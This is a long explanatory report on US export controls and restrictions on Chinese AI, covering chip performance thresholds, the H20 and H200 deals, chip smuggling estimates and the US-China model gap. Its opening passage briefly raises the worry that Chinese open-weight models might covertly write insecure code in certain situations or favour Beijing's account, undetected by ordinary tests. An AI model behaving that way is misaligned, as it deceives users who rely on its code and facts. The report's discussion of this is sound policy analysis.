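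The worry about servers is sensible when someone uses DeepSeek's own app or API, which send prompts and documents to the company. But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, and an agency could run them on its own computers without sending anything to China. The remaining danger is that the model itself might, for example, write insecure code in certain situations or favour Beijing's account of events. A joint House report (House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026) warned that ordinary tests might miss such differences. This makes Chinese weights a poor choice for sensitive government work, even if the data stays within the agency.

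Private companies are a harder problem for Washington because many of them like Chinese models. The House report found that these models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, close to the frontier in performance and easy to adapt. It also found no American open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance. *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the government wanted to restrict companies' use of the models.

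Officials considered several ways to discourage companies from using Chinese AI without banning it, including security warnings and limits on government purchases. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, added that Commerce had considered in 2025 whether to put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which it said would effectively block American access to their technology. That is misleading, because the Entity List restricts exports to listed organizations, and an American who downloads a file that DeepSeek has already published is not exporting anything to DeepSeek. A listing might deter customers, but it would not make the download illegal.

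Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Commerce had listed none of the open-weight companies over claims that they had copied American models. The DeepSeek ban followed within days. It does not bind private companies, but The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that it could still influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. For instance, a contractor that sells to both agencies and businesses may prefer to maintain a single product without DeepSeek.

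The ICTS rules would be a more direct way to ban the models, since a company headquartered in Hangzhou clearly meets the test for Chinese control. Enforcement would be much harder than with cars, because customs officers can stop a car at a port, but anyone can copy a model's weights, retrain them and publish the result under a new name. Opponents could also invoke the Berman Amendment, since a freely published file looks more like informational material than a modem does, although no court has settled whether model weights qualify.

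The House report compared Chinese models with Huawei's equipment, which had also spread because it was cheap and worked, but proved expensive to remove. The comparison is fair as a warning about price and habit, but a company can often replace a downloaded model without replacing physical equipment, and the Chinese developer cannot switch off the company's copy or quietly update it. The risk of dependence grows if American companies build their products around these models and the developers then start charging for newer versions, which the report said had begun to happen. Its main recommendations were to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and work with allies on lasting rules.

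## Controlling chips by performance, 2022 to 2026

BIS's controls on AI chips depend on what the product can do, whereas the later car rule depends on who controls the supplier. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send a sufficiently powerful chip to China, whoever is buying it. BIS therefore has to define "sufficiently powerful" with numerical thresholds, and a chip designer can build a product that scores just below them.

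### The October 2022 test

The control began on 26 August 2022, when the government told Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The A100 was then the usual chip for training large models, and the H100 was about to replace it. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD, a smaller rival, received a similar letter. On 7 October BIS published a rule that applied the same idea to every chipmaker.

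A chip fell under the main test in the rule if it met two conditions:

- Processing power: its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- Interconnect speed: it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second can often perform 600 trillion 8-bit ones, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases, so a company cannot change a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

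BIS included interconnect speed because the thousands of chips that train a frontier model have to keep exchanging results, and a chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. The A100 scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set both thresholds to catch it.

### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that met only one. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with its speed cut from 900 to 400. Both did the kinds of arithmetic that AI uses most as fast as the original chips.

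This was legal under BIS's rule, but it meant that a Chinese company could buy an H800, with more than three times the processing power of an A100, without the licence that an A100 required. The H800's slower connections to other chips made training harder, though engineers can partly make up for this by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

### Total processing performance

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition and made processing power enough on its own. It named the measure total processing performance, or TPP:

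TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work a chip does when it trains or runs a model. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Their advertised speeds, in trillions of operations per second, already count both, so they only need to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Chipmakers also advertise a doubled speed for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS ignores it.

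For example, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The table applies the same calculation to Nvidia's published specifications for the versions it sells for large servers.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | At or above 4,800? | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Yes | 600 | 2,039 |
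| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Yes | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Yes | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | Yes | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Yes | 900 | 4,800 |

The new test covered both the A800 and the H800. It also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. BIS had given companies until November to comply, but on 23 October it told Nvidia by letter that the requirement already applied to its data-centre chips.

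Companies could get around a per-chip threshold by selling more, smaller chips, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. If a company split a design with a TPP of 8,000 into two chips of 4,000, each measuring 400 square millimetres, both would be below 4,800 but would still need a licence because each would have a density of 10 (4,000 ÷ 400). A chip can pass only if its performance is low for its size, which makes it expensive to manufacture for the computing power it offers.

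BIS also created a lower tier of chips that companies could sell to China after notifying the agency and waiting for a reply. This tier started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the lower tier too.

The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries, and to companies with Chinese parent companies wherever they were located. BIS worried that chips sold outside China would end up there.

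### The machines that make chips

Limiting sales of American chips would achieve little in the long run if China could make equally good ones. The October 2022 rule therefore also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which for processors meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything newer. It barred Americans from helping these factories without a licence, even if the equipment was foreign. Some equipment makers withdrew their American staff from Chinese factories within days.

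American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking machine, but not in lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. It had never shipped one to China because the Dutch government had withheld a licence since 2019. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet machines, can still produce 7-nanometre chips if a factory prints each layer several times. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make the advanced versions of these machines.

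The United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, because their companies could otherwise have sold China the equipment that American companies no longer could. The three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. Neither government named China in its rule. The United States then used its own rules to restrict some older ASML machines that contained American parts. The Dutch took over licensing those machines in September 2024.

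In December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 more kinds of equipment. It applied some of them to foreign-made machines through a foreign direct product rule but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption gave other countries a reason to adopt similar controls. It was also more respectful of allies than the 2020 rule that had forced TSMC to drop Huawei, although the allies knew that Washington could use that method again.

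### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip also needs memory to hold the model it is running. High-bandwidth memory consists of chips stacked and placed next to the processor, so data travels a short distance over many parallel connections. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

In December 2024 BIS required licences for high-bandwidth memory that could move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. A common type moves 819 gigabytes per second from a stack of about 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS said that every stack then in production exceeded the limit. It applied the requirement to the Korean factories through another foreign direct product rule, this time without exempting South Korea.

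The control covered memory sold separately but not memory already attached to a processor. It targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which needed memory stacks for their own products, and did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20 with its memory attached.

### The H20 letter and the 15 percent deal

The H20 was poor at training models but good at running them. A language model generates its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip may have to read the model's weights from memory again for each piece. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads from memory, therefore often matters more than the speed of its arithmetic. The H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100, and TPP does not measure bandwidth.

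On 9 April 2025 the government sent Nvidia another letter, requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology by selling them Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

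The chip did not change between April and August. Lutnick's argument about dependence might justify selling it, but the link between the sale and magnets supports the suspicion that the administration was treating a security control as something to trade.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS kept that threshold, but since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026).

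Adding memory bandwidth to the test closed the gap that the H20 had exposed. The ceiling on total processing performance (TPP) is just above the score of AMD's MI325X (about 20,900) and far below that of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 (roughly 36,000). Other license applications still face a presumption of denial.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

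- Supply: exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Quantity: the total computing power of a product exported to China must not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers since that product's launch.
- Users: the buyer must not be a military or blacklisted organisation or give one remote access, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other countries.
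- Testing: an independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

Under the quantity limit, Nvidia can export to China at most half as many units of a chip as it has sold to American customers. A chip designed only for China, like the H800, has no American sales, so none could be exported. The limit for a chip will also grow very slowly once American customers move on to newer ones. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cited an estimate that the limit would allow China just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

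Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions on users, because Chinese companies can move chips after they arrive or hide behind shell companies. One condition bars a Chinese company that rents out the chips from passing the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

The rule also treats Chinese companies better at home than abroad. BIS reviews applications case by case when a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but presumes that it should refuse when the data centre is in Malaysia. This is hard to explain on security grounds, since the Chinese government has more power over chips in Shanghai.

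The policy resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. By late 2026 Nvidia had released two generations of chips after the H200's, so China was again allowed to buy technology a couple of generations old. But the ceiling is fixed, so BIS would have to raise it to keep the gap from growing.

### Beijing's response and Nvidia's sales

In July 2025, soon after the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a back door, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H200. According to reports that Tang and Tran cited, it warned companies to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary and approved some imports on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips,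 under a "70:30" ratio.

These restrictions suited Beijing, which wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers and had good reason to distrust a supplier that Washington had cut off in April and restored in July. Beijing could let in enough H200s to relieve a shortage without letting its companies depend on them.

Nvidia had shipped its first H200 chips to China by August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). The Chinese news site ifeng put deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent at about 10,000 chips each, although the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each company (*H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, 2026). These sales then made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

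Sales then grew before stopping. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation in its third quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. That omission alone would be weak evidence that sales had stopped, because Nvidia had also left them out in August and then sold the $2.4 billion of chips.

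The third-quarter sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. At $30,000 per chip, they would amount to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the estimated limit. For most of 2026, then, Chinese policy probably limited H200 sales more than the American quota did.

### Charging for permission

Both deals put a price on sales that the government had previously restricted on security grounds, and both raised legal problems. ECRA forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H20 deal began as an informal agreement with no published regulation. The administration designed the H200 deal more carefully, using a 25 percent tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so the chips have to enter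 the country for testing, which lets the government charge the tariff.

Critics object that if H200s would strengthen the Chinese army, paying the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make them less dangerous. If the chips are harmless, ECRA's instruction to use controls only as far as necessary suggests that Nvidia should be free to sell them. They also argue that the money gives the government a reason to approve doubtful sales and weakens Washington's case to the Dutch and Japanese, whose companies have given up Chinese customers on security grounds.

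Supporters can reply that security is a matter of degree. Selling China older chips may keep its developers using Nvidia's software, take customers from Huawei and pay for research that keeps American companies ahead, as the "run faster" strategy intended. A tariff makes each chip more expensive, so Chinese companies can afford less computing power. The tariff revenue also gives the public some compensation for the remaining risk.

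The argument for selling the H200 to China is reasonable, though Tang and Tran found no sign that access to it was slowing China's efforts to replace American chips. The argument for the 25 percent tariff is much weaker. It raises the price of Nvidia's chips and helps Huawei compete, which would defeat the purpose if the government wanted Chinese developers to depend on Nvidia. A quota could limit China's computing power instead, and the January rule already has one.

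The sums are also small. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. The charge makes more sense as a way to present the sales as a good deal for taxpayers than as a security measure. The testing and user checks are meant to serve security, but BIS could have required them without the tariff.

### Licences for five more countries

A company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips for its own data centre generally needed no American licence, unless it had a Chinese parent company. BIS therefore had no application to review before the chips shipped. This gap became a scandal in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion.

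ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports allegations that Megaspeed evaded US restrictions by routing large quantities of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed said its business was lawful and the claims lacked verifiable evidence, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025. It questioned Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime.

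Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and no relation, stepped down on 12 November after reports of a romantic relationship between the two. The New York Times had earlier suggested that US officials believed she was a Chinese spy. The attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no such conclusion, and Beijing rejected the allegation.

On 16 November BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had found these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The same rule also limits rented computing for Chinese companies.

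The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, described Commerce as "scrambling to show" that it was tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. It also noted that Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi and often acted against Beijing before such meetings. Both may explain the timing, but BIS is unlikely to have written a 132-page rule in the four days after Huang's departure.

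Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November. By then the board had set up a committee to oversee export controls, and it said senior US officials had contributed to its decision, according to *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026). On the same day, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, citing the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users (Kanchwala, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*).

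Morrison Foerster explained that the new requirement exempts buyers and users with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS can investigate and punish American companies more easily, which is a fair reason to treat them differently, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over local firms that have done nothing wrong.

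BIS learns from a licence application who the first buyer is, but not where the chips will be a year later. Smugglers can also move their business to a country that is not on the list. Checking the chips' location would address both problems. Tang and Tran reported that Nvidia had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in, though apparently only for Blackwell chips. They also reported that early versions of the technology were accurate to within a few hundred miles. This accuracy is too low to distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, but high enough to show that a chip sold to either country is now in Beijing.

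## What the chip controls achieved

The United States restricted China's access to chips so that China would have less computing power, and therefore weaker AI, than it would otherwise have had. Researchers can estimate how much computing power China has and how far its models trail American ones, but the effect of the controls is much harder to determine because no one can observe what would have happened without them.

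Most estimates count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, 400 A100s count as 126 H100s. The measure ignores memory bandwidth, so it understates the usefulness of chips like the H20.

### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch later used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and put about 10 percent in China and 72 percent in the United States (*Geopolitics of AI*). Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5 and 10 percent, since Epoch thinks smuggled chips in China make up about 3 percent of the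 world total.

Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few other restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, it would have about twice as many as it does. The controls explain only part of that difference. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and American companies then spent so much on chips that China's share would have fallen anyway. Chinese AI companies also have less to spend. By Epoch AI's count, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

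Chinese factories have not made up the shortfall. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Rented computing is the biggest unknown. Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total computing power. One counted chips and Western cloud access and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other added up the computing that Chinese companies need and got 2.8 million, but admitted in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* to a lot of guesswork. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million for remote access alone. The top of that range is the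 most that Chinese companies could be renting, and they probably rent far less. If the true figure were near that maximum, the controls would mostly have changed where the chips Chinese companies use are located.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), approaches the total from both ends of the trade:

1. Diversion. Epoch listed allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of 530,000.
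2. Resale. Epoch multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave 700,000.

Combining the two, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

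The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggled chips, with a median of about 25 percent. The estimated total is four times the number of known chips if they found 25 percent, but only 1.25 times if they found 80 percent.

Two cases also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, the Justice Department charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro over the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 never went to China, the alleged total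 falls by about 40 percent.

Epoch's estimate for 2024 is close to an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. But Epoch used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz reported in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that the Nvidia chips that had reached China despite the restrictions would use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would be equivalent to roughly a million H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

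Some of the mismatch in trade figures has innocent causes. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are being shipped, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears differently in each country's data. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But Nanos and colleagues calculated that servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

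Documents that name restricted chips record only tiny quantities. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases prove that the trade exists but are a poor guide to its size, because smugglers have a strong reason to keep the chips' names off the paperwork.

### The gap between the models

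American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in spring 2026, when it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

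P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it. CAISI estimated ability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

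DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The estimates differ partly because CAISI included non-public tests, which developers could not have trained on. On one of these, a test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96 percent. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a party to this rivalry, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

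By some measures, the gap between US and Chinese models looks very small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are, since two models that both get nearly full marks on an easy test may score very differently on a harder one.

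The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it was comparable to the best American models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in American and British government tests of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, took those results to mean a lag of about six months.

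A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched one proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. The size of the gap in months depends partly on which American model the analyst picks, so scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, preferred to compare trend lines. A fair estimate of the gap in mid-2026 is six to eight months.

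### What the gap would have been without the controls

The seven-month gap could exist whether or not the controls worked. Chinese companies might have been seven months behind even without them, or might have caught up by now if they had been free to buy chips. Comparing Chinese models with American ones cannot settle this, because the two countries differ in much more than access to chips. Epoch's average also provides no baseline from before the controls, because it starts in 2023, after the first rule.

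By Stanford's count, American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, a gap that would leave China behind even with free trade in chips. Meanwhile, published research and the copying of American models' answers have helped China keep up. China also never felt the full effect of the controls, because its companies smuggled and rented chips. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If so, Moonshot built one of the best Chinese models by getting around the controls, and the model's quality is weak evidence of how the company would have done under them.

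Indirect evidence suggests that the controls make it harder for the buyers they target to get computing power. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would not pay that if they could easily get enough computing power elsewhere.

Chinese developers have also complained of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge to training with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weaker results or persuade Beijing to allow imports. But they made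 these statements to Chinese audiences and investors, who would normally prefer to hear that their companies were doing well.

Simple arithmetic shows how a large shortage of chips could produce a small gap in months. Suppose developers in both countries know the same methods, and that effective computing power (the quantity of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows by a factor of g each year in both. If the United States has k times as much as China, then China reaches any given American level after this many years:

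lag = log k ÷ log g

| American lead in computing power (k) | Lag if effective computing power grows 10-fold a year | Lag if it grows 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 times | 13 months | 9 months |

The growth rates are illustrative, so the closeness of these lags to the measured ones means little. The calculation is more useful for showing how the lag depends on the growth rate and the size of the lead. Doubling the American lead from six times to 12 adds less than four months to the lag in either case, and the faster AI improves, the fewer months any given lead is worth. But a short lag can still matter if models improve a great deal in that time.

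### Better methods or more chips

If AI improves mainly through better methods, a country might need fewer chips to keep up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress. He said Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, so the finding about algorithms is awkward for its position.

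About 33,000 H100s could perform that many operations in three months if they ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. China has the equivalent of perhaps two million H100s, so a large Chinese company that knew Anthropic's methods could assemble enough chips to train a comparable model. The controls are therefore unlikely to prevent any particular training run.

But companies need computing power to discover better methods, because they try many ideas on smaller models and most fail. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with few chips can run fewer experiments, and it also has to divide those chips between research and serving customers, as Lin complained. If methods leak quickly from American laboratories, Chinese companies can copy them and skip much of this experimentation, but the shortage of chips will matter more over time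 if the best methods stay secret.

Some critics argue that a shortage of chips made Chinese developers more efficient, and some evidence supports them. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. But Anthropic also became much more efficient while it had access to the best chips, so scarcity cannot be the only reason companies look for better methods. When Chinese companies publish their methods, American companies can use them on more chips.

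### Chinese substitutes

Restrictions on chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Epoch estimated that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power for Chinese companies. Part of this large shift in market share came from Nvidia selling less, and Huawei's total output remained small.

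Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began. The national chip investment fund it set up in 2014 raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second, in 2019, and 344 billion in its third, in 2024. The second phase was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The existing policy seems to have sped up, but that may be partly because of excitement about AI.

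A better test would compare firms or technologies that came under the controls with similar ones that did not. Good comparisons are hard to find because the controls cover a narrow set of products, and Beijing subsidises those products most heavily. Counting patents has another weakness, since a Chinese company may patent a workaround that performs worse than the machine it lacks. Comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's is a more direct measure, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to trail by three to four years through 2030.

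### The cost to American companies

The New York Fed estimates that American suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value. That averages $857 million each, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, which implies about 150 companies. The study compares the suppliers with other American firms, which removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general fall in share prices. The comparison is less reliable if something else hit the suppliers at the same time, and many of them are in the chip industry, which has sharp booms and slumps of its own. If rivals picked up some of the suppliers' lost business, the difference between the groups would also be larger than the loss to the country. The study is better evidence about blacklists than about performance thresholds. Crosignani and colleagues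 published it in April 2024, so it covers neither the H20 letter nor the H200 sales.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* emphasised that suppliers struggled to find new buyers. Nvidia was an exception, because for much of this period American companies wanted more of its best chips than TSMC could make, so the chips it could not sell in China went to other customers. It could not redirect the H20 in the same way, because it had designed that chip for China, and this led to the $4.5 billion loss in 2025. Jensen Huang estimated that year that China could be worth about $50 billion in annual sales to Nvidia, though he was lobbying for permission to make those sales, and Beijing has since discouraged them.

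Chip equipment makers gained for a while. Applied Materials earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in fiscal 2023 and 37 percent in fiscal 2024, as Chinese factories bought the older machines that the controls still allowed. Some of those sales were probably stockpiling, which brings forward revenue from later years.

### Success or backfire

The strongest argument for the controls is that China has far less computing power than the United States and has not caught up, despite its talented engineers and heavy copying. Its developers say they are short of chips, and its companies pay a premium to smuggle them. McGuire argues that China is becoming more reliant on American technology, because even Kimi K3 needs advanced chips to run and American companies make almost all of them. On this view, leaks in the controls are a reason to tighten them.

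The best argument against the chip controls is that Chinese models are still only months behind, while the controls have given Huawei a protected home market. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad, while Washington loses the influence it had when Chinese developers depended on Nvidia. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* pointed out that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed Soviet-bloc technology without preventing it.

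The evidence so far favours the first case. The controls have very probably reduced China's computing power, and this has probably kept its models some months further behind than they would otherwise have been. Most of the harm that critics predict has not happened yet, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia's in China, let alone compete widely abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* shows what would make the critics right. Rhodium, a research firm, projected the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030 under looser and stricter American policies:

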